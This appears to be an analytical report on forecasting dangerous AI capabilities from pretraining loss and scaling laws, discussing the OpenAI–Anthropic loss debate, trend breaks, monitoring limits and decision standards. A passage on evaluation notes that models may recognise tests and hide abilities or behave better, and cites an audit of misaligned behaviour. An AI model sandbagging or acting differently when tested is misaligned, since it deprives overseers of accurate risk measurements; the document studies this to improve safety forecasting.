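In late 2026 the two leading developers argued publicly about how much can be inferred from loss. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued for using loss to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and loss has recently fallen about seven times faster than the earlier trend.

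On this scale, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not predict which ones, saying, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be".

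Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is loss on a different scale). They would not go past a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The argument for using loss is that it reflects a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities nobody is testing for yet.

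Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants.

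To show the effect, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's version adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared with Epoch AI's published scores. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on the exchange. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only losses from the same company can be compared.

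| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. That is slightly more than the gap between o3 and Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026 that scored 169.9. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points less than o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

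Searching over formulas cannot fix this if loss is the only input. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, so any smooth formula will give them almost the same score and be wrong by about 11 points for at least one of them. A program free to use any shape of curve could fit these models better by adding a sharp peak near a loss of 0.902, but the peak would be useless for predicting the next model's score.

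Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the index is a poor guide to which company is ahead. This doesn't affect the comparisons Kaplan's argument relies on, which are between models from the same company.

OpenAI's longer record suggests the same thing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite almost three years between them, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Mowshowitz also mentions reasons to doubt the record, including the small amount of held-out data and a change of tokenizer after GPT-4.

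Kaplan also objects that developers could game a limit on loss. 机器之心 lists several ways to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. This would cost a developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To make a model look worse on a capability index, however, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Davidmanheim replies that loss is still harder to game than most plausible measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it.

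Even honest developers can report losses that can't be compared, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 500 tokens and the other into 600, the losses per token are 2.00 and 1.67. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

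Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the larger ones showed less misaligned behaviour. Scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

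Pachocki never proposed using loss alone, so the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Safety forecasters can therefore take a low loss as a warning that a model is probably dangerous, but they can't conclude from a high loss that it is safe.

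### What a task score leaves out

Predicting a benchmark score instead of loss solves only part of the problem, because a dangerous capability usually depends on what a person can do with the model's help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. These simulations measure how much the model increases the novices' success rate. A model could score highly on a biology exam but barely increase that rate if the novices' main difficulty is laboratory work.

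A score also depends on elicitation, which means finding the tools, prompts and supporting software that get the most out of a model. Pimpale and colleagues assumed little elicitation in the forecast that was about 20 points too low. A threshold forecast should assume that some users will put a lot of effort into elicitation, and that tools will keep improving after the model's release.

Average scores can hide rare successes. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts scores 1 percent, but someone who can try 300 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and the person can tell which one worked. Tests can also miss rare harmful behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a million uses would produce about 100 cases.

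Models that recognise a test are a harder problem, because they may behave better than usual or hide an ability during an evaluation. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. The error would then grow with capability, so a curve fitted to the scores could level off while the real ability kept rising. More test questions would not help, since they would all have the same bias. Loss has an advantage because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, on ordinary text that doesn't look like a test.

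Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that measurement is also getting harder for the abilities that matter for automating AI research. These are among the abilities developers most need to forecast.

### Which quantity to forecast

A safety forecast should predict whatever triggers the safeguards. This will usually be how often the finished model, or a person using it, succeeds at the dangerous task with the best tools they are likely to have. Loss should be one input to that forecast, along with the amount of reinforcement learning and the quality of the tools.

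A forecast based on loss alone is still useful, but it gives something closer to the latest date for crossing a threshold than the earliest. Suppose models with a loss of 1.93 can do a dangerous task after ordinary post-training. The scaling law predicts when a new model will reach 1.93, but heavier reinforcement learning could give the same ability to an earlier model with a loss of 1.96.

Separating the effects of loss and reinforcement learning requires models in which the two vary independently, and the seven in Kaplan's comparison are far too few to identify a formula with both inputs. Until there are more such models, the forecaster can predict an intermediate measure taken after all training is finished, such as a capability index or success on single steps of the task, and then relate that measure to the dangerous task. Each step introduces its own errors, but the forecast no longer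 leaves out most of the training.

Developers should keep forecasting loss alongside the task score so they can see when the two disagree. If a new model's loss falls as predicted but its success at a dangerous task doesn't rise, the ability may have levelled off. The developer should first rule out poor elicitation and the possibility that the model recognised the test.

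## Watching for a break in the trend

A law can pass every test described so far and still fail later, because the tests use existing models and developers may build the next ones differently. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much methods changed between 2019 and 2025. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, a law fitted to the 2019 methods would overstate the computation needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44. Training computation currently grows fivefold a year, so this error is equivalent to about 2.4 years of growth.

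### Formulas with breaks built in

One response is to use a formula that can bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws into one smooth curve. With a single break, the formula is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as the amount of training data, and y is the loss or error. The constant a is the floor, and b scales the part of y above it. The exponent is c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. The break comes at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

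In tests on published results, this form extrapolated best on 69 percent of image tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 percent for the runners-up. However, most of the examples used data from around a break. Caballero and colleagues also note that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so each extra break makes a good fit weaker evidence.

A sharp break barely affects the data before it. If c₁ is 0.3 and f is 0.1, then halfway to the break the bracket lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 0.003 percent, which no realistic set of training runs could detect. At ten times the break, the reduction is 50 percent. A gradual break, with the same c₁ but f = 1, gives a reduction of 11 percent at the halfway point, so a forecaster has some chance of seeing it coming.

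Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only with results from models trained on at least 720. Averaging more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size did not remove the problem. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several inputs at once, but the formula still needs data close to each break.

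These breaks occur as developers scale up a single training process. When they change the process itself, the earlier data may contain no sign of the change.

### OpenAI's loss in 2026

The loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 appears to contain a trend break. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of its 13 models against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

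A forecaster at the end of 2025 would have had only the first line. Suppose that line gives a loss of 0.88 in February 2026, which roughly fits the published losses. Nine months later it gives 0.86, while the second line gives 0.76. The first line would not reach 0.76 until mid-2031, so anyone who had tied safeguards to that loss would have expected to need them more than four years later than they did.

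The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's estimate that loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier slope also depends heavily on one model. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved until 2026. That single drop is larger than the earlier trend line's total fall over three years.

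One explanation for the fast pace is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and spare computing power all at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If this is right, the pace may not last.

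A break in the trend of loss over time might not mean that the scaling law has failed. The law relating loss to computation can still hold perfectly if the trend broke because the developer started to use more computation each year.

The break could also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, but doubts it is right. OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, and the newer one tends to cut text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. This might have made the old trend look too flat, but it wouldn't explain a sudden fall in 2026. According to METR's reading in Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which a fault in OpenAI's test data can't explain. The change is less clear for Anthropic because its loss had kept falling in the years before.

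To decide between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how much computation and data went into each of the 13 models. They would also need the losses measured per character and on a second, larger set of text. If all the models' losses lie on one curve when plotted against computation, OpenAI simply scaled up faster. If the recent models lie below the earlier models' curve, its methods improved.

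### Whether other measures broke too

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It did not find strong evidence in the fourth, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Two separate lines best predicted the first three measures, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

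WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models to improve. A law for some other dangerous ability might therefore show no such break.

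The pattern was different in early 2026, when, according to Techkoll, loss began to fall faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index showed a break. METR's tentative explanation, from 5 December, is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their capability comes from this skill and how much from lower loss.

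A trend in the best score from any company can also hide the trends at individual companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a series of posts begun that year, separates the Epoch index by developer and shows that only OpenAI's trend broke in 2024. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, which suggests that one change in training reached the two companies at different times. A developer should therefore check a law against its own models as well as the industry's best.

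Time horizons are harder to use for this purpose than their smooth chart suggests:

- *Shape of the trend.* *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the horizons about equally well. A steady exponential reaches tasks of one month in September 2028, on average, and an accelerating curve does so in November 2027. An S-curve almost never gets there.
- *Size of the horizons.* ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every reanalysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of how long people take are systematically wrong.
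- *Changes in method.* According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but earlier models' by less. A correction like this changes the slope even though no model has changed.

Progress on benchmarks may also speed up more than progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

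### Whether a two-part line always fits better

A sceptic could reply that all these breaks prove little, since a line with a bend in it can never fit worse than a straight one. That is true, so the test has to be whether the bend improves the fit by more than luck would. A common method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each fitted constant:

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{S}{n} + k \ln n$$

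Here n is the number of data points, S is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of constants. A lower BIC is better. A joined two-part line has two more constants than a straight one, the date of the break and the second slope. With 13 models, it has to reduce S by about a third to have the lower BIC.

This test is easy to pass with so few points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, noise alone would produce a cut that large about one time in six. That figure is approximate because the calculation treats the break date as an ordinary constant, but the program searches for the date that most improves the fit. A simulation much like the shuffled-error test for scaling laws avoids this approximation. The analyst generates 1,000 datasets from a single straight line with realistic noise and counts how often the best false break improves the fit as much as the break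 found in the actual data.

A bend in a trend can also be tested on later data, as Epoch AI did with eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early results, predicted the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. An unnecessary bend would tend to make these predictions worse. Using two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted well, which is good evidence that a break happened. But analysts thought of separating the models this way only after reasoning models had appeared, so the result isn't evidence that anyone could have predicted the break.

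These methods don't always show clearly whether a trend has broken. Korenblit fitted a two-part line to METR's horizons and found a break in early 2024, with a far steeper slope afterwards. Weighting the two-part line and a straight line by how well each predicted left-out data gave the two-part line 64 percent of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

### A monitoring procedure

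Since nobody can estimate a future break in advance, a developer who relies on a law has to notice one soon after it happens. The developer should:

1. Fix the law, its constants and the scoring method, and publish prediction limits before the next model exists.
2. Check every new model against the limits as soon as it has a score, including models the company hasn't released.
3. Suspend the law if a model does better than the limits allow, or if two in a row do worse.
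4. Give any refitted law a new version number and repeat the earlier tests, keeping the old forecasts and their failures on record.

For a straight-line trend, the limits at date t are

$$\hat{y}(t) \pm q\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t-\bar{t})^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

where ŷ(t) is the forecast, s is the typical scatter of the models around the line, n is the number of models and t̄ is their average date. The multiplier q is about 2.3 for 95 percent limits with ten models. The last term widens the limits as the forecast moves away from the data.

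The table applies this to the OpenAI example, assuming ten models spaced evenly from late 2022 to the end of 2025 and a scatter of 0.02.

| Month in 2026 | Old trend's forecast | Lower limit | Loss on the new trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.841 |
| August | 0.869 | 0.811 | 0.802 |
| November | 0.864 | 0.803 | 0.763 |

The monitor would not have detected the break by May but would have by August, about six months after it happened. With more scatter, detection would have taken longer.

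Until a new version has passed the tests, nobody may use a suspended law to justify delaying a safeguard. The rule is stricter about models that do better than expected because they could cross a threshold early. If the law is right and errors are independent, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one of the next dozen models will breach the limit for better-than-expected results and cause a false alarm. That seems acceptable, since a false alarm leads to a review and some unnecessary caution.

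Small errors in the same direction also deserve attention. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* notes that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all arrived one to three months ahead of a trend in which METR's time horizon doubles every seven months. The chance that four particular models would all be early by luck is one in 16. But among a dozen models, the chance of at least four early ones in a row is about 30 percent, while the chance of at least six in a row is only about 6 percent. Forecasters should therefore investigate after four in a row and suspend the law after six.

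The limits also have to allow for error in measuring the new model, which is sometimes too large for the check to work. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, when a steady path to the forecast would have put the horizon at about 7. But because METR had too few long tasks, the 95 percent interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result couldn't formally breach any limit near 7. Cotra still concluded that the forecast was much too low. When a measure becomes this imprecise, the developer can no longer check the law and should suspend it until a better measure is available.

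A developer knows when it changes its methods, so it often has warning of a possible break in the trend before any statistic could detect one. If it adds a new stage of training, uses a new source of data or suddenly increases reinforcement learning, it should suspend its use of the law before the first model built that way is tested. It can then train a few small models with the new method and check whether the old law still fits them.

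The rule on refitting prevents a law from surviving just because its constants keep changing. Suppose the developer in the example had added the May and August models to the data and refitted the line each time. November's miss would have shrunk from 0.10 to 0.07, while the largest allowed miss would have grown from 0.060 to 0.064, so a clear breach would have become a marginal one. Refitting is often the right thing to do after a break, but the new version is based on only a few models and has no record of successful forecasts.

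## Deciding how much a forecast may rest on the law

Even after suspending a law, a developer has to decide when to test its next model and when to start building safeguards. The leading AI companies already tie some of these decisions to forecasts, but they have published little about how good the forecasts must be.

### Where forecasts already affect decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI can bring a model under the framework partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. It starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It also requires extra safeguards during development if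 it forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

When OpenAI evaluates a model under the framework, it fixes in advance the score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold, and it treats the ability found in any one round of testing as a lower bound. The framework's main text has no comparable rules for forecasts. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is now revising the framework.

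One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for AI that automates research, depends directly on a trend. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computation, so a year at double the rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

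The threshold therefore depends on the formula for the normal rate. Suppose near-equal fits put that rate anywhere between 6-fold and 12-fold a year. An 81-fold gain in one year equals about 2.5 years of progress at the slower rate but only 1.8 years at the faster one, so the choice of fit determines whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Overestimating either rate can delay the finding that a model has crossed the threshold.

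Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside reviewers who examine one comment on the strength of its reasoning. They could object to a poor forecast, but the policy's main text contains no standard for judging forecasts.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Setting one requires a forecast. If a score rises by 10 points a year and assessments are six months apart, the threshold must be at least 5 points below the critical level, or 10 points if the rate of progress might double. Google DeepMind can adjust the threshold when progress speeds up or when a model triggers the alert but turns out to be far from the critical level. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and an outside review,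 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the limited external accountability.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most explicit about forecasts. It requires companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties. But the code doesn't require evidence that the forecasting method has ever made a correct prediction.

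OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how the company meets the EU code and a California law, says that when OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. It would help if a developer relying on an empirical law used such a record to list the results that would make it suspend the law's use. Rules like these can also spread beyond the companies that write them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

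### Acting on a small probability

How good a forecast must be depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If missing a threshold would be 50 times as bad as evaluating early, the developer should evaluate early whenever the chance of missing a threshold is above 2 percent. If the early evaluation would prevent only half the loss, the cutoff rises to 4 percent.

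The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and the real one could be much higher. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If missing a threshold adds a 1 percent chance of $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion. A $1 million evaluation is then worth running whenever the probability that the model crosses the threshold is above 0.1 percent. Few forecasts could justify a probability that low, so it is simpler to test every frontier model before release, as OpenAI's framework already requires.

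Forecasts are more useful for safeguards that take longer to build. An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous today, but if the developer needs an 18-month security upgrade, it should have started 18 months ago. Training computation grows about 11-fold in 18 months at the current rate, so the developer needs a law that holds at 11 times the computation of its largest run so far. That range is short enough for the developer to test the law on finished runs.

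Some safeguards are also expensive, and the developer can use cheap precautions to decide whether they are needed. Suppose a full set of safeguards costs 20 on the same scale, which makes it worthwhile above 40 percent. A forecast gives a 5 percent chance that the next model crosses the threshold, which justifies an evaluation but not the safeguards. If the evaluation flags 90 percent of models that have crossed and 10 percent of those that haven't, the chance changes as follows:

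| Result | Chance that the model has crossed | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evaluation | 5% | Evaluate |
| One negative | 0.6% | Wait |
| One positive | 32% | Evaluate again |
| Two independent positives | 81% | Add the safeguards |

In August 2026 OpenAI went through a similar sequence with a model called Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical ability at cyberattacks, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. By 18 August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary, OpenAI was already strengthening its monitoring and security. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computation. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded after further evaluations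 that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's first warning came from testing Astra, not from a fitted law, so the case is no evidence that such laws work. One correct alarm is also weak evidence about how many would be false. But the case shows that a developer can accept a substantial burden before the evidence is complete. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, which is much stricter than waiting for the probability to reach 40 percent. That makes sense if missing a threshold is far more than 50 times as bad as running an evaluation.

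### Why compute planning needs less

Mistakes in planning a training run do less harm than mistakes in a safety forecast. Under the corrected scaling law, a developer with Chinchilla's compute budget who used the original fit's faulty constants would have gotten a loss of 1.978 instead of 1.974, which is equivalent to wasting about 15 percent of the computation.

The same faulty constants changed the estimate of the computation needed to reach a loss of 1.90 by a factor of 19, or about 1.8 years of growth at the current rate. The error made the predicted date too early. An equally large error in the other direction would have left a developer without safeguards for nearly two years.

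Planners can also often check a recommendation cheaply. Suppose two laws recommend different ratios of data to model size, and choosing the wrong one would waste 15 percent of the budget. Training one small model at each ratio would cost 2 percent of the budget in total. If these trials can settle the question, they are worth running when the chance of choosing wrongly is above 2/15, or about 13 percent. Below that, planners can use the law they trust more and compare the final loss with the forecast. But a small trial can't show what would happen if a forecast missed a capability threshold.

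### How medicine and banking grade their models

Medicines regulators and bank supervisors have long had to decide how far to trust a model, and they demand more evidence when more depends on it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses the risk of an AI model used to support a decision about a drug by the model's influence, meaning how much of the evidence for the decision comes from it, and by the consequence of a wrong decision.

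In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants need monitoring in hospital after a dose. Both influence and consequence are high, so the FDA expects strong evidence that the model works. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong decision could still be serious, but the model has less influence because the manufacturer also tests samples before release. A company whose model falls short can therefore add other evidence instead of abandoning the model. An AI developer could do the same by basing a decision on both a law's forecast and an evaluation.

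Banking has more experience with checking forecasts against outcomes. Since 2024, the Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) have had banks grade their models by importance and complexity, with people independent of the developers checking them. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has a numerical test for models of trading losses. Each day the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed only 1 percent of the time. The supervisor counts how often the bank exceeded it over about 250 trading days, and the count affects how much capital the bank must hold:

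| Days over the limit in a year | Capital multiplier | Chance of this result if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.5 | 89% |
| 5 to 9 | 1.7 to 1.92 | 11% |
| 10 or more | 2.0 | 0.03% |

The penalty increases gradually because chance can make a good model look bad, or a bad one look good, in a single year. A model whose losses really exceed the limit on 3 percent of days will still have four or fewer of those days in about 13 percent of years. A trading desk whose losses exceed the limit on more than 12 days in a year has to stop using its own model and apply a standard formula.

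AI developers can't copy this directly, because a bank gets about 250 results a year and a developer may finish only two or three very large training runs. If a developer publishes 95 percent limits that really hold only 70 percent of the time, there is still a 34 percent chance that three runs will all fall inside them. The other checks therefore have to provide much more of the evidence. Even daily testing didn't protect banks from a trend break. During the 2008 financial crisis, many of them exceeded their limits far more often than their models had predicted.

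### Three grades of use

The standard below follows the same principle and has three grades. Exploration means using a law to suggest experiments or explanations, where a mistake does little harm. Compute planning covers the size of a model and its training data. The strictest grade is for decisions about capability thresholds, and a law must meet every requirement of that grade before a developer may use the law to delay a safeguard.

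| Check | Exploration | Compute planning | Capability thresholds | What the pass level rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search record | Settings, seeds and number of runs | Full record, including rejected formulas | Full record, with the final test data held by an outside body | Evidence that logs help auditors; outside custody is a judgement |
| Planted-law test | Optional | Search recovers the law in at least 8 of 10 tries | At least 36 of 40 tries, and at most 4 of 40 when a rival is planted | Statistics for the precision of 40 tries; the pass marks are judgements |
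| Shuffled-data test | Optional | Improvement beats all of 19 runs with shuffled errors | Improvement beats all of 99 | Calculation for the odds (1 in 20, 1 in 100); choosing between them is a judgement |
| Limit checks | Note any failures | No impossible values up to the planned run | The same up to the largest run forecast, with every input known to matter included | Logic for impossible values; the list of inputs is partly a judgement |
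| Extrapolation test | Predict the largest models from the smaller ones | One correct forecast at least as far beyond the data as the planned run | Nine correct forecasts in a row, registered in advance, at least as far beyond the data as the decision requires | Evidence that errors grow with distance; the number nine depends on judgements |
| Forecast range | Best fit is enough | Range of recommended sizes | Earliest and latest dates from all near-equal fits, for the ability that triggers the safeguard | Evidence that near-equal fits diverge; measured noise sets the tolerance |
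| Monitoring | None | Compare each finished run with its forecast | Check every new model against published limits, and suspend the law after a breach | Calculation for false alarms; the acceptable rate is a judgement |

The shuffled-data test applies only when a developer claims that a new formula improves on the standard law. If a search fails the planted-law test at the strictest grade because the data can't separate two laws, the laws can still be useful. The developer should report forecasts from both, but can't use the later forecast to justify a delay.

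The grades are sensible for the laws that are easiest to judge. LaSR's BIG-Bench law fails the limit checks for ordinary models, so it is suitable only for exploration. The standard scaling law has a good enough record for planning training runs over the distances at which a developer has tested it. However, it doesn't qualify for threshold decisions by itself, because pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. A law for a dangerous ability is unlikely to have nine registered successes yet, because the first forecasts of this kind were published so recently.

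### Why an unproven law may advance a safeguard but not delay it

A law that hasn't met the strictest grade may still justify bringing a safeguard forward, but not delaying one. The evidence for the law is the same in both cases, but delaying a precaution that takes little effort requires much more trust in the law than bringing it forward.

Let w be the probability that the law is right. If the law gives a chance p₁ of missing a threshold, and the reviewer would otherwise put it at p₀, the overall chance is

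$$p = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_0$$

Suppose the reviewer would put the chance at 20 percent without the law, but the law implies zero. Skipping an evaluation requires an overall chance below 2 percent, so the reviewer has to be more than 90 percent sure of the law. Now suppose the reviewer would put the chance at 0.5 percent without the law, but the law gives 50 percent. The overall chance rises above 2 percent once the reviewer is about 3 percent sure of the law.

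The table repeats both calculations for more expensive precautions, keeping the loss from a missed threshold at 50.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking above | Trust needed to bring it forward | Trust needed to delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 90% |
| 5 | 10% | 19% | 50% |
| 8 | 16% | 31% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 80% | None, since 20% is already too low to act |

The rule therefore holds for cheap precautions, but with these figures it reverses when a precaution costs more than about a seventh of the loss. Halting development is one of the most expensive precautions, and OpenAI specifies it for models at the Critical level until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. An unproven law shouldn't trigger a halt, but it can trigger an evaluation, which would give much better evidence for or against one.

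The requirement of nine forecasts comes from the 90 percent figure. If all failure rates seemed equally likely at the start, then after n correct forecasts and no wrong ones, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2), or 9 percent after nine successes. A reviewer who wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent would need 29 correct forecasts with no failures. Both figures assume that the forecasts are independent and that nothing important changes, so nine is closer to a minimum than a guarantee. A developer can collect many of these successes on small runs, provided those forecasts extrapolate by as large a ratio as the real decision requires.

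A delay also has to be measured against a default date, which the developer has to set without using the law. Anthropic's schedule of reporting every three to six months could supply default dates for evaluations. Moving one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds closer to the critical level would count as a delay, so an unproven law couldn't justify it.

The developer also needs a rule for which formulas can bring safeguards forward. If 20 formulas each predict a crossing date with an independent error of about a year, the earliest date will on average be 1.9 years too early. The developer should therefore decide which formulas count before seeing any dates, and leave out any that fail the limit checks.

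### False alarms, gaming and expert judgement

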